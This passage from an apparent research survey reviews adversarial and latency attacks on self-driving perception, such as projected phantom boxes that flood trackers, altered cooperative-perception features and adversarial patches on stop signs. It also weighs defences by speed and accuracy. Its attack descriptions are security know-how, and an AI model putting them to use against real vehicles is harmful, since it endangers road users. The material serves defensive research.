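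Gu and colleagues report a later measurement on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer that Nvidia sells for robots and vehicles. The attack raised the average number of tracks from 21 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 ms. This misses a 100 ms deadline, though a car at 50 km/h travels less than 2 m during the extra delay. The attack was also far from subtle. It lowered a standard tracking accuracy score from 57 to 1, so the car had inaccurate tracking as well as a delay.

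SlowPerception applied the idea physically, using a projector that cost about $500. Ma and colleagues projected a repeating series of patterns onto surfaces in two car-park scenes, one with a U-turn and one with a left turn. The phantom boxes change shape from one pattern to the next, so the tracker opens new tracks instead of extending old ones. The team filmed the scenes from the viewpoint of a moving car and ran the recordings through the YOLOv5 detector and three trackers on three computers.

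The delay ranged from 0.8 to 5.7 s, with a reported average of 2.5 s, although the 18 individual results average 2.4 s. Tracking caused 99% of the delay, while NMS took about 2 ms. The delay depended heavily on the tracker, averaging about 0.9 s with OC-SORT, 1.5 s with SORT and 4.7 s with BoostTrack+. BoostTrack+ is the most accurate of the three on the standard benchmark and also computes visual features for every box.

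These delays depend partly on how efficiently the tracker is coded. SORT needed roughly 1.5 s to handle about 1,850 tracks on desktop and server machines, whereas the tracker in the Jetson measurement handled nearly as many in 0.14 s on an embedded computer. The same projected patterns might cause a much shorter delay in a vehicle with an optimised tracker.

Ma and colleagues tested how such delays affect a car by adding the average delay measured with OC-SORT to two driving simulators. In one scenario, another car changes lanes in front of the victim, and in the other, the victim approaches a stop sign. They ran each scenario ten times at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 miles an hour). The victim collided or ran the stop sign in 58 of 60 trials, or 97%. The survey lists this figure as a collision rate, but it includes the stop-sign trials, and the victim collided in 28 of the 30 lane-change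 trials.

For comparison, two earlier attacks were adapted for the projector. They produced delays of about 0.3 s, which led to two missed stop signs and no collisions in 120 trials. The real deadline in these scenarios was therefore between 0.3 and 0.9 s. That is well above 100 ms, but the projector attack can still cause delays that long. However, the trials gave the simulated car a fixed delay instead of exposing it to the projected patterns, so they do not show how the attack would develop as the car moved.

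### Delay by radio

In cooperative perception, cars exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. They usually share features, which are arrays of numbers that a network computes from a LiDAR scan. In the CP-FREEZER attack, the attacker controls one participating car and knows the victim's network. The attacker sends altered features that make that network propose large numbers of phantom boxes, all of which NMS then has to compare.

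Wang and colleagues tested four cooperative perception algorithms on recordings from OPV2V, a public collection of simulated driving scenes. They counted an attack on a frame as successful if processing took longer than 1.5 s, a threshold they took from research on time to collision.

| Algorithm | RTX 2080 Super: mean time without and with attack | Frames over 1.5 s | RTX 4090: mean time without and with attack | Frames over 1.5 s |
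|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.04 s, 2.98 s | 99.6% | 0.02 s, 1.29 s | 1.1% |
| CoAlign | 0.05 s, 4.08 s | 100% | 0.02 s, 1.73 s | 99.8% |
| V2VAM | 0.04 s, 1.01 s | 15.3% | 0.02 s, 0.48 s | 0% |
| Where2comm | 0.05 s, 2.25 s | 96.9% | 0.03 s, 1.04 s | 0.6% |

The paper's headline result, a slowdown of more than 90 times and delays beyond 3 s with 100% success on a real vehicle testbed, therefore comes from CoAlign on the older GPU. The testbed was a real vehicle's computer, on which the team replayed the recordings, and no car drove under attack. On the newer RTX 4090, three of the four algorithms almost never exceeded 1.5 s. But with a deadline of 100 ms, the mean time under attack is too long in every row of the table.

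The box counts suggest that the software is again part of the problem. AttFusion took about 3 s with an average of about 1,200 boxes before NMS. In Groundswell, a camera attack described in the survey, about 19,000 candidates went into NMS, yet the whole detector took only 41 ms. The gap is probably too large to be explained only by the fact that three-dimensional boxes can be rotated and are harder to compare than upright rectangles. The public code for cooperative perception may have a slow NMS implementation.

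### Are attacks on NMS "just fantasy"?

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) tested whether published attacks on camera detectors would matter in a realistic system. Their evaluation framework, EVADE, covers four attacks with public code, seven hardware platforms and 15 YOLO models. They concluded that such attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form.

Part of their case is that the attacks transfer poorly between models and datasets. Gu and colleagues report that an attack computed for one YOLO version or model size did not work on another, so the attacker would need to know the exact model in the car. Two of the attacks use a single pattern for all images, and these patterns failed even when the researchers switched driving datasets.

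To test the deadline, Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes and compared the results with budgets of 100 to 500 ms. On a GPU, the detectors could not pass on enough candidates to make NMS exceed these budgets. On a CPU, the outcome depended on the model's limit on candidates. NMS could take 2 s with YOLOv5, which has a limit of 25,000, but stayed under 500 ms with YOLOv8, which has a limit of 8,000. The team inferred these conclusions from timing curves and known limits, because they did not time every attack on every device.

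In tests by Wang and colleagues, two attacks pushed detection past a real-time limit of 33 ms, even on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU. Both this and the seemingly opposite result above can be true, because a detector that takes 50 ms misses a 33 ms deadline but easily meets one of 100 ms. The most aggressive version of Groundswell raised the detector's time from 15 to 41 ms, which also falls between those two limits, but the detector lost 82% of the real objects. With a stealthier version, the detector kept 64% of them and took only 24 ms.

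EVADE is convincing about NMS on a GPU, since a few tens of extra milliseconds are unlikely to cause a crash by themselves. But it did not time the tracker, where the delays of a second or more in SlowPerception arose. Monteuuis and Petit also co-authored CP-FREEZER, so they do not dismiss latency attacks altogether.

### Removing NMS moves the problem

Detectors without NMS are no longer far too slow for embedded computers, although Wang and colleagues still considered them so in 2024. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on a Jetson AGX Orin. Under its weakest attack, which hardly slowed anything, YOLOv10-n and the ByteTrack tracker together finished 99% of frames within about 6 ms.

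TrackFlood tests whether such a pipeline is immune to latency attacks, using a deadline of 33 ms. The attacker knows the detector and can alter the digital image before the detector receives it. For each detector, TrackFlood computes one fixed pattern and adds it to frames from KITTI driving recordings that were not used to compute it. The pattern's strength is the largest change it makes to any pixel value, out of 255. A change of 8 is hard to see, but a change of 32 is usually noticeable.

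| Detector and tracker | Strength 8: slowdown, frames late | Strength 32: slowdown, frames late |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n, ByteTrack | 1.5×, 0% | 6.9×, 62% |
| YOLOv10-n, OC-SORT | 2.1×, 0% | 13.5×, 100% |
| YOLO26-n, ByteTrack | 1.2×, 0% | 3.1×, 0% |
| YOLO26-n, OC-SORT | 1.4×, 0% | 5.1×, 72% |
| RT-DETR-l, ByteTrack | 1.1×, 0% | 1.9×, 26% |
| RT-DETR-l, OC-SORT | 1.1×, 0% | 2.2×, 78% |

The detectors never slowed by more than 1%, because they do the same arithmetic for every frame. All the extra time came from the tracker. At attack strength 8, no frames were late with the trackers in the table. At strength 32, between none and all of the frames were late, depending on the combination of detector and tracker. Another tracker, BoT-SORT, produced some late frames even at strength 8 when it also corrected for the camera's motion. But that correction is slow regardless of the attack. With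 RT-DETR, it made 70% of frames late even when the attack slowed the pipeline by no more than 1%.

These totals assume that the detector and tracker run one after the other. If they work on different frames at the same time, the tracker can take longer without reducing throughput until it becomes the slowest stage. A driving system could also weaken the attack by discarding many of its phantoms before tracking, because they were objects such as chairs, umbrellas and dining tables. Gu and colleagues did not test an attack limited to objects that belong on a road.

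### Limits on work

The most direct remedy is to limit how much work the system accepts. In their survey, Gu and colleagues stress that the limit must be in the right place. An admission cap restricts what enters a computationally heavy stage, for example by passing only the 1,000 highest-scoring candidates to NMS, while an emission cap applies to the stage's output, after the work is done.

EVADE's best-known defence is an emission cap, which limits the number of detections. Lowering the cap from 300 to 10 reduced the number of boxes NMS output under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. This did not make NMS faster, because the cap applies only after the boxes have been compared. The cap also protects the tracker only partly, as SlowTrack remained effective with a cap of 500 detections. Monteuuis and colleagues chose the cap of 10 to match a collection of everyday photographs, but at a busy crossing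 it would discard detections of real people.

TrackShield, a defence that Gu also developed, puts admission caps inside the tracker and removes tracks that look like phantoms. Against SlowTrack on the Jetson, the caps alone reduced tracking time from 140 to 13 ms, and removing suspicious tracks as well reduced it to 6 ms. The share of frames that missed a 50 ms deadline dropped from 100% to 0.7%, while the defence added about 1 ms of work per frame. It restores only the timing, so the car gets its list of objects on time, but the list is still badly corrupted. When the team switched to a tracker that computes visual features for each box before the capped step, tracking under attack still took about 11 s.

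*TrackFlood* places a simpler cap between the detector and the tracker. With RT-DETR, a limit of 10 boxes cut the slowdown at strength 8 from 8% to 1%, but the tracker then received only 42% of the detections in ordinary frames. That loss is not justified when the attack causes no late frames even without the cap. A cap could be much more useful against the strong attack, but Gu and colleagues tested it only against the weak one.

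In cooperative perception, Wang and colleagues tried box limits below the default of 1,000 and still measured slowdowns of up to 20 times. ROBOSAC, a defence against false data, looks for a dishonest participant by running perception repeatedly with different groups of cars. It restored most of the lost accuracy, but each repetition was slow, so the increase in AttFusion's processing time went from 81 to 778 times the normal time.

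A system can also stop processing after a set time. This limits the delay, but the planner gets an incomplete list of objects or none, and the car needs a rule for what to do next. If the car stops safely, an attack that would have caused a collision leaves it stranded in traffic instead. That is much better for passengers, but a person with a projector could still block a road.

### Training the detector to ignore phantoms

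Underload, the defence by Wang and colleagues, uses adversarial training that is meant to prevent phantom boxes, without changing NMS. It concentrates the changes to the training images on the background, because phantoms appear there most easily. Training continues until an attack produces fewer boxes than the particular computer can process in time, as calculated with the NMS formula above.

On a Jetson Orin NX, a smaller relative of the AGX Orin, this raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second. The time per frame fell from 77 to 23 ms, which meets the 33 ms deadline. On BDD, a collection of road scenes, the accuracy of YOLOv5s fell from 50.7 to 34.6 points out of 100 on clean images, but rose from 4.7 to 26.5 under the Overload attack. A manufacturer would have to accept a much worse detector on every trip for protection against an attack that may never come. The tests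 also did not include an adaptive attack.

Retraining did even less for cooperative perception. After five rounds of training with CP-FREEZER's altered features, three of the four algorithms no longer detected anything useful. The fourth, V2VAM, still worked, but the attack increased its processing time by 19 times the normal value, compared with 24 times before retraining. Wang and colleagues say this is because training a network to be accurate under attack does not make it fast. Underload suggests that a camera detector can achieve both, at least when fewer false boxes also mean less computation.

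### The attacker's deadline

An attacker who reacts to the victim's current view also has little time. Guesmi and colleagues studied this problem in 2022 with ROOM, which prepares part of an attack in advance so that little remains to compute when the target image arrives. Computing the whole attack after the image arrives is hard. The version of TrackFlood that tailors its changes to each image needs 40 rounds of optimisation for a YOLO detector. To finish between two frames at 30 frames a second, each round would have to take less than 1 ms.

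CP-FREEZER faces the same limit. The attacker has only the victim's previous frame and must predict how the scene will change by the time the message arrives. The attack on Where2comm increased processing time by 48 times its normal value with this prediction, but by only 0.7 times without it. Wang and colleagues report 50 ms per iteration on their testbed. If one iteration means one optimisation step, the ten steps in their experiments take half a second, during which a LiDAR that scans ten times a second captures five more frames.

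An attacker can avoid the time pressure by preparing patterns in advance. The fixed pattern in *TrackFlood* is weaker than one tailored to each image, but it needs no computation on the road. The patterns that SlowPerception's projector repeats in a loop also need none.

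## Which defences are fast enough for a moving car?

Most attacks aim to cause errors in perception rather than delays, but defending against them can slow the car's response. The delay depends mostly on when the defence runs. Adversarial training finishes before the car leaves the factory, but every frame has to be processed by a filter that cleans the camera image or a system that runs several detectors and compares their answers. Wu and colleagues timed all three defences on the same detector, so their figures are the best starting point for a comparison.

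### Hardening the detector in training

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that make the loss L small on normal images. Adversarial training searches for weights that keep it small even after an attacker has altered the image. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, write the goal as

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum runs over every alteration δ within the attacker's budget

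Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, x is an image, y is its correct label and E is the average over the training images. In practice, training alternates between attack and repair:

1. Alter a few training images so that the loss rises, usually in several small gradient steps.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using the correct labels.
3. Attack the next images from scratch, because the network is now a different one.

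The hardened network is no larger than before, so the extra computation is all in training, where each step of the attack needs another pass through the network. PBCAT avoids most of these extra passes by using each gradient computation to update both the adversarial alteration and the network's weights.

The narrowness that Almutairi and Barnawi criticised also appears here. When Wu and colleagues trained a detector on patched stop signs, the ASR of a strong stop-sign patch fell from 73% to 19%. Against square patches on people, the same detector did slightly worse than an undefended one, with an ASR of 65% instead of 59%.

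An attacker can also make a new patch for the hardened detector. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested this over five rounds in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. They made a patch that hides people from YOLOv10, trained the detector on it, then repeated the process with the hardened detector. Every hardened detector coped better with the first patch than the original detector did. But the later patches were on average much more harmful, including to detectors they weren't made for. In the simplest version of the experiment, patches lowered the detector's average precision (AP) for a single class by 0.10 on average, compared with plain grey squares of the same size. Training on several patches per round and on all the earlier ones helped, but Bayer and colleagues concluded that adversarial training alone is not enough.

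PBCAT is meant to cover more kinds of attack by combining two alterations during training. It makes strong changes to small parts of each object, chosen where the network is most sensitive, and adds faint noise over the whole image. Li and colleagues tested it on images of people, some wearing clothes with an adversarial texture, against an attacker who knew the defence. For one such texture, average precision (AP) rose from 0.2 to 60.2 out of 100. For an ordinary patch it rose from 37.3 to 77.6, and on clean images it fell only from 96.2 to 95.4.

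These are the best results for adversarial training against physical attacks among the studies here, but they come from Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. FCOS is a one-stage detector, which is closer to what a car would run, and its score against the ordinary patch rose only from 53.9 to 58.0. Li and colleagues did not test any YOLO model.

### Cleaning the image first

Input purification cleans or masks suspicious parts of an image before the detector processes it. It needs no new detector, which is an advantage when the existing one has already been validated.

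Local gradient smoothing (LGS) relies on the busy texture of many patches. It computes the image gradient, which is how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel (not the loss gradient that attackers use). It then divides the image into blocks and dampens those where sharp changes are unusually dense. The arithmetic is simple and fast, but LGS also smooths lettering, railings and leaves because they have busy textures too.

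JPEG compression is an even simpler defence. The car compresses and decompresses each frame before detection. JPEG describes small blocks of pixels as sums of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones only roughly. This can remove an alteration of a few brightness levels per pixel, but the shapes on a printed patch survive because they are as bold as the lettering on the sign.

Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a second neural network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. Because the network often finds only part of the patch, a completion step extends the marked area to a full square, which the system then removes from the image. This works well for square patches with a noisy texture, but patches with irregular shapes or realistic-looking patterns can defeat it.

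Jedi measures entropy, which is high where pixel values are hard to predict from one another. It marks the regions with unusually high entropy and fills them in from their surroundings. A smooth patch has lower entropy, so it is harder to find this way.

Diffusion purification rebuilds the entire image. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's alteration. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images, then removes the noise in many small steps. The method is slow because each step requires a pass through a large network. *Beyond Crash* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models, reports about 200 ms per frame for DiffPure. It measured 10.7 ms for LGS, which is fast enough for a system that runs 20 times a second, but the study's attack patches still worked after the smoothing.

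### Speed, accuracy and protection compared

Wu and colleagues give each running time as a multiple of λ, the time that their undefended detector, the small version of YOLOv5, takes to process one image, including NMS. Their frame rates imply that λ is about 14 ms on a Jetson AGX Xavier, the predecessor of the AGX Orin. The last four columns of the table give the ASR of patches added digitally to photographs. SysAdv is a patch optimised for the sizes at which a stop sign appears in images from a real car's camera.

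| Defence | Time per frame | Clean mAP | Stop sign, SysAdv | Stop sign, smooth SysAdv | Person, square patch | Car, freely placed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1λ | 0.562 | 73% | 38% | 59% | 87% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 1λ | 0.539 | 19% | 9% | 65% | 50% |
| LGS | 1.1λ | 0.472 | 52% | 41% | 30% | 67% |
| SAC | 5.6λ | 0.558 | 73% | 38% | 12% | 53% |
| JPEG | 6.7λ | 0.537 | 75% | 36% | 57% | 88% |
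| Jedi | Not measured | Not measured | 66% | 48% | 33% | 87% |
| AdROD, always on | 13.1λ | 0.541 | 20% | 15% | 9% | 29% |

(ObjectSeeker, a defence with a proof, took 96.6λ.)

If the same ratios hold on the Xavier, SAC would take about 79 ms and JPEG about 95 ms. Both would just meet a 100 ms deadline for detection alone but miss a 33 ms one. The JPEG ratio is the least certain because compression runs on the CPU and the detector runs on the GPU, and the relative speed of the two varies between computers.

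JPEG compression did almost nothing against any of these patches, so its speed hardly matters. SAC cut the attack success rate from 59% to 12% for square patches on people, but it apparently never changed the outcome on stop signs. For all four stop-sign attacks in the study, the attack success rate with SAC was the same as with no defence, to three decimal places.

In this test, an attacker facing LGS would have done better with the ordinary patch than with the smooth patch designed to evade it. The ordinary patch still gets past LGS 52% of the time. Smoothing weakens the patch, which fools the undefended detector only 38% of the time and succeeds only slightly more often when LGS is used.

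Attackers can do more damage by optimising against the filter directly. When Li and colleagues did this, the detector scored 24.1 with LGS, below the 37.3 it scored with no defence.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a larger test of 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Against patches made without knowledge of the defence, LGS raised the average score for detecting people from 31 to 72, compared with 61 for SAC and 59 for Jedi. Adaptive attacks easily got past both SAC and LGS. PAD was the most robust filter, but it uses a large general-purpose segmentation network and takes about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 m.

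This pattern probably arises because a filter that runs in a few milliseconds is usually simple enough for an attacker to account for when optimising the patch. PAD resists such adaptive attacks because its large network is hard to optimise through, and DIFFender, a diffusion-based filter, resists them because its output is partly random. Both properties tend to make a defence slower. NutNet, which uses a smaller generative model, was among the faster defences and gave the best protection in the ordinary tests, but it was more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than DIFFender.

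Researchers disagree about how robust Jedi is. Zheng and colleagues consider it relatively robust, because an attacker who lowers a patch's entropy also weakens the patch. In Li and colleagues' tests, Jedi scored 64.4 against an ordinary patch, the highest of the filters tested, but only 2.3 and 0.7 against adversarial clothing. The entropy argument seems to hold for small patches but not for patterns that cover most of a person.

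### What does "real-time" mean?

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for small embedded computers and describes it as suitable for real-time use. The filter cuts the image into overlapping windows, about 50 pixels wide, and measures how strongly each window depends statistically on its neighbours. An isolation forest, which is an outlier-detection algorithm, picks out the most unusual windows. The filter then simplifies these windows, keeping 85–90% of their information, to try to remove the effect of an adversarial patch.

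For person detection, the team reports these running times:

| Computer | Time per image | Images per second | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop (Lambda Tensorbook) | 0.33 s | 3.1 | 4.5 m |
| Jetson Orin | 0.78 s | 1.3 | 11 m |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 1.38 s | 0.7 | 19 m |

These figures exclude the detector's time and are for filtering an image of only 416 by 416 pixels on a CPU. None of them meets a 100 ms deadline.

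Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that the filter preserves throughput because it works on the next images while the GPU handles the current one. They process two to four images at a time because the filter takes roughly two to four times as long as the networks in their classification tests. This can keep the GPU busy, but it does not reduce latency and may add to it. At 30 frames a second, the first image in a batch of four waits 100 ms for the last. That would be fine for sorting through recorded surveillance video, but a car needs the result for the current frame.

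PatchBlock is "real-time" only in the sense that it is faster than the alternatives. In the paper's comparison, it took 0.32 s per sample and Jedi took 1.13 s. Neither is fast enough for a moving car, though a different implementation of Jedi might be faster. Under attack, PatchBlock raised the score on one dataset from 14% to 93%, but those percentages would fit 2 and 13 out of 14, so the sample may have been tiny. The threat model includes an attacker who knows the defence, but the paper reports no results for an attack designed to beat it.

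### A new detector for every frame

Wu and colleagues' own defence, AdROD, relies on the attacker having to optimise a patch against a particular detector. If the car picks different detectors at random for every frame, the attacker can't know which ones will process the patch.

To produce so many detectors, AdROD uses a HyperNetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. Random numbers go in and a detector comes out. A standard HyperNetwork for the small YOLO model has 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector itself, and is hard to train. AdROD therefore keeps the factory weights Θ of each layer and generates only a correction:

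Θ' = Θ + B · A

If Θ is a b × a matrix, then B is b × r and A is r × a. Wu and colleagues set the rank r to 4. For a layer with 512 × 512 weights, the HyperNetwork then generates 4,096 numbers instead of 262,144. The whole generator shrinks to about 10 million parameters, or 1.6% of the standard size.

Varying the weights alone was a weak defence. Even with a training penalty for detectors that were too alike, an ensemble of ten lowered the ASR of the SysAdv patch only from 71% to 61%. AdROD therefore also shuffles the pixels within each 4-by-4 block of the image, in an order that comes from the same random numbers as the weights. Each generated detector has learned to process images shuffled in its own order. The shuffling also scrambles the patch in a way its maker could not plan for. With both measures, the ASR fell to 20%.

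This first version kept every box that any of the ten detectors produced, including all their false ones, and clean mAP fell from 0.562 to 0.424. The always-on mode, AdROD-I, wins most of that back with a better way of combining the results:

1. Run ten generated detectors on the shuffled frame and the factory detector on the original.
2. Keep every box from the generated detectors with a confidence of at least 0.5.
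3. Among the less certain boxes, keep the ten on which the generated detectors disagree most.
4. Merge the result with the factory detector's boxes, and prefer the factory box where both found the same object.

The third step works because a patch rarely fools all ten detectors equally. Some detectors give an attacked stop sign a high score and others a low one, whereas all ten tend to give an ordinary false detection similar scores. With this rule, clean mAP is 0.541 and the ASR stays at 20%. But the system needs 13.1λ per frame, so it runs at only 5.4 frames a second on the Xavier.

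The on-demand mode, AdROD-II, runs only the factory detector and a light tracker until an object disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames. This is suspicious because objects that drive away shrink before they vanish, and objects that pass behind something disappear gradually. AdROD-II then generates detectors one at a time until it has found every missing object again. When idle, it runs at 1.03λ, or 68.7 frames a second. Under attack in an outdoor test, it averaged 5.08λ, or 13.9 frames a second.

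### AdROD outdoors and against informed attackers

In the outdoor test, Wu and colleagues fixed a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera toward it from 20 m away. Without a defence, the patch had no effect beyond 12 m. It hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m and in all frames between 8 and 4 m, then became less effective within 4 m. The defence's always-on mode cut the average attack success rate to 2.5%, and its on-demand mode cut it to 5.8%. A detector trained on patched stop signs did about as well without extra processing per frame, but its designers had to know which object the attacker would choose.

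Results were less favourable in a third-party vehicle security challenge. A car drove at 20 km/h and recorded ten frames a second with a wide-angle camera, which made the sign appear smaller.

| Patch version | No defence | Always on | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised at high resolution | 76% | 31% | 34% |
| Optimised at low resolution | 72% | 22% | 34% |

AdROD still more than halved the attack success rate, but the patch hid the sign in a fifth to a third of the frames. The exact rates are consistent with totals of 29 and 32 frames, so each row probably comes from about three seconds of video. That is too little to show how much worse AdROD performs on an unfamiliar camera, although the drop in performance from the outdoor test is large.

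Wu and colleagues tested the always-on mode against adaptive attackers with increasing knowledge, up to everything except the random numbers that the car draws while driving. The attackers generated detectors of the same kind and looked for a patch that hid the sign from all of them. The best patch raised the ASR from 20% to 26%. They also tried to make the detectors agree with each other, so that the disagreement rule would not recover the sign, but this attack was less effective.

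This is better evidence than most filters have. Oddly, though, attackers who optimised against ten generated detectors did worse than those who used two. Their patches fooled even the plain factory detector in only 22–33% of cases, compared with 73% for the original patch. More information should not hurt an attacker, who can ignore it, so the optimisation may have failed. If so, a more patient attacker could do better than 26%.

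AdROD also defends only against attacks that hide real objects, so it does not stop projected phantoms. Semi-transparent films over the whole sign defeated every defence in the study once the films were opaque enough.

### Does the car stop?

Wu and colleagues then tested both modes in a driving simulator, where a car approached a patched stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h. Perception ran 20 times a second, and the car began to brake only after detecting the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive.

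The undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. With AdROD, it missed none up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h the always-on mode still missed none, but the on-demand mode occasionally missed one. At that speed the sign is in view for fewer frames, so the tracker may not have a stable track of it before the patch takes effect. Without a track, the defence can't register that the sign has disappeared. The car also travels 1.7 m at 40 km/h during the three-frame wait, which lasts 0.15 s at 20 frames a second.

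When the team lowered the perception rate to between 5 and 10 frames a second, the on-demand mode missed more stops at 40 km/h. At five frames a second, the car travels 6.7 m in the 0.6 s that three frames take. The always-on mode still missed none, which matters because it reaches only about five frames a second on the Xavier. However, the team describes lowering the update rate but not delaying each result, and a real always-on system would have both a lower rate and a delay. The test also provides little evidence about moving objects, because a stop sign is stationary.

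### The worst case of the on-demand mode

Wu and colleagues point out that the on-demand mode's average of 13.9 frames a second, or 72 ms per frame, meets a deadline of 100 ms. But a deadline concerns the slow frames. According to their cost formula, an active frame takes

T = (1.21k + 1.03) · λ

where k is the number of detectors that AdROD-II generates before it stops. The average of 5.08λ corresponds to a k of about 3.3. The maximum is ten, and with λ at about 14.1 ms the time grows like this:

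| Generated detectors | Time in λ | Time on the Xavier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (idle) | 1.03 | 15 ms |
| 3 | 4.66 | 66 ms |
| 4 | 5.87 | 83 ms |
| 5 | 7.08 | 100 ms |
| 10 | 13.13 | 185 ms |

In the worst case, the on-demand mode is therefore as slow as the always-on mode, at close to 190 ms. It misses the deadline whenever it needs more than about five detectors. It runs all ten when it can't find a missing object again, so it is slowest when the defence is failing.

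An attacker could probably cause this at will. AdROD-II starts when a tracked object vanishes abruptly, whether or not the object was real. A phantom that appears long enough to be tracked and then disappears will therefore start it, and the generated detectors will search for something that isn't there. The projector attack by Ma and colleagues produced boxes that appeared and disappeared in this way. Wu and colleagues recognise that brief false detections can start the ensemble by accident, and they propose shutting it off with a warning if it recovers nothing for a sustained time. They did not test an attacker who triggers it deliberately.

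The shut-off rule limits the damage from a single phantom, but it may not help against a phantom next to a patched sign. AdROD-II stops early only once it has found all the missing objects, and it shuts off only if it can find none of them. If it can find the sign but not the phantom, neither condition is met. Read literally, these rules would keep all ten detectors running for as long as the phantom stays on the list.

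Capping the ensemble at four detectors would keep every frame at about 83 ms and remove the problem, at least on this computer. It would probably weaken the protection, since smaller ensembles let more attacks through in the always-on mode. With Faster R-CNN, however, the on-demand mode with a maximum of four detectors reduced the attack success rate from 64% without a defence to 7.1%. Testing the same cap with YOLO would be easy and more informative than another average.

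### Checking one moment against the next

AdROD-II's trigger belongs to an older family of defences that check for consistency between video frames. Real objects move smoothly, but an attack often works in one frame and fails in the next. Xiao and colleagues used this idea in 2019 to build AdvIT, which detects attacked video frames. It estimates how each part of the picture is moving, uses that to predict the current frame from earlier ones, and compares the network's output on the predicted frame with its output on the real one. A large difference suggests an attack. AdvIT needs motion estimates and extra passes through the network for every frame, whereas AdROD-II's tracker works on a handful of boxes and adds just 0.03λ.

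All such checks have trouble with consistent attacks. If a patch hides the sign from the moment it comes into view, there is no earlier detection to show that it is missing. Wu and colleagues think constant suppression is hard to achieve in practice, and their outdoor test supports this, but they suggest running the ensemble from time to time as a precaution. Brief gaps can also go unnoticed, because the ensemble does not start if the sign reappears after two missed frames.

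Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, apply the idea to a single number, the distance to the stop sign. Their test vehicle is a small laboratory car with a depth camera and a simple LiDAR. A pretrained forecasting model predicts how the distance should develop, and a tiny added network with 921 parameters uses the forecast to compute a corrected distance. The system then blends the two values:

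d_used = (1 − w) · d_camera + w · d_corrected

The weight w is 0 while the camera and LiDAR roughly agree, and rises toward 1 as the difference between them grows. Under normal conditions, the system therefore uses the camera's distance unchanged. The LiDAR readings only determine the size of the correction, because they were too sparse and noisy to use as the distance.

The car stopped correctly in 30 of 30 stops without an attack, 5 of 30 under attack, and 24 of 30 under attack with RACF, although the description of the trials implies 20 stops per condition. Most of the remaining failures came from attacks that lasted 3 s, which is too long for a forecast to cover.

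One cycle took 49 ms on average. This includes the round trip to a separate server, which was needed because the car's own computer was too weak. That is fast enough for a toy-sized vehicle at 1 to 2 m/s, which moves at most 10 cm per cycle. Under strong simulated corruption, the remaining distance error was about 0.32 m, more than half of the 0.60 m at which the car was supposed to stop.

The attack was also crude. Patches prevented a stop only when they covered 90% or more of the sign, and those that covered 30% or 60% never did. A plain piece of cardboard that size might have worked equally well, but Tsai and colleagues report no such control. The RACF results are better evidence that a car can cope with briefly losing sight of a sign than that it can resist adversarial patterns.

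### What protection costs on an ordinary day

Besides taking time, a defence can reduce accuracy on clean images. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, LGS lowered mAP by 0.090, adversarial training and AdROD by about 0.02, and SAC by almost nothing.

The loss of accuracy on clean images from adversarial training varies widely. It was 0.01 in Bayer and colleagues' experiment and less than one point out of 100 for PBCAT, but 16 points for Underload, Wang and colleagues' training method against latency attacks. A common explanation is that a network of limited size has to give up some fine detail that helps on clean images because attackers can exploit it. Li and colleagues call it an open question whether robustness to physical attacks has to reduce accuracy at all. The results from PBCAT and from Bayer and colleagues suggest that at least some protection is possible with little loss of accuracy,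 though Bayer and colleagues' defence was also easy to break.

Defences that raise an alarm have a different problem, which is false alarms. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, tested four defences on networks that compute a steering angle directly from a camera image, and none of them stopped all five attacks. Feature squeezing was the best at detecting attacks. It runs the network on the original image and on simplified copies, for example with fewer colours, and raises an alarm if the steering angles differ by more than a threshold. With a strict threshold, it caught nearly every attack but also flagged 40% of normal frames, while with a looser one it caught 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of normal frames.

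Even a 5% false-alarm rate means three false alarms every two seconds at 30 frames a second. If one frame in a million were under attack, only about one alarm in 64,000 would be real. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row would help, but it would delay detection, and false alarms tend to cluster because an odd-looking scene stays odd for a while.

The consequence of a false alarm matters as much as its frequency. If the car brakes or hands over to a human, even one false alarm per trip is too many. A filter that erases suspected patches can do harm without warning. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with printed patches, PAD often mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. A false alarm in AdROD-II uses only computing time, as long as the car has some to spare, so its designers can set a sensitive trigger. Shortening the wait from three frames to one cut the outdoor ASR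 from 5.8% to 3.3%, but then almost every flicker in the factory detector's output started the ensemble. Waiting five frames raised the ASR to 7.9%.

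## Can a defence come with a proof?

Several of the filters that clean camera images worked well until someone designed an attack against them. A certified defence is supposed to end this cycle, because its proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. For an image x, a certificate has the form

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within the limit

Here f is the defended network. The limit may be a distance between the two images or an area the attacker can repaint.

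The formula doesn't guarantee that f(x) is correct. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images for which the answer is both correct and certified. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) points out that its check needs the true label, so it can't guarantee the answer for an individual image that a deployed system sees. For a car, certified accuracy only estimates how often the guarantee would hold on similar images.

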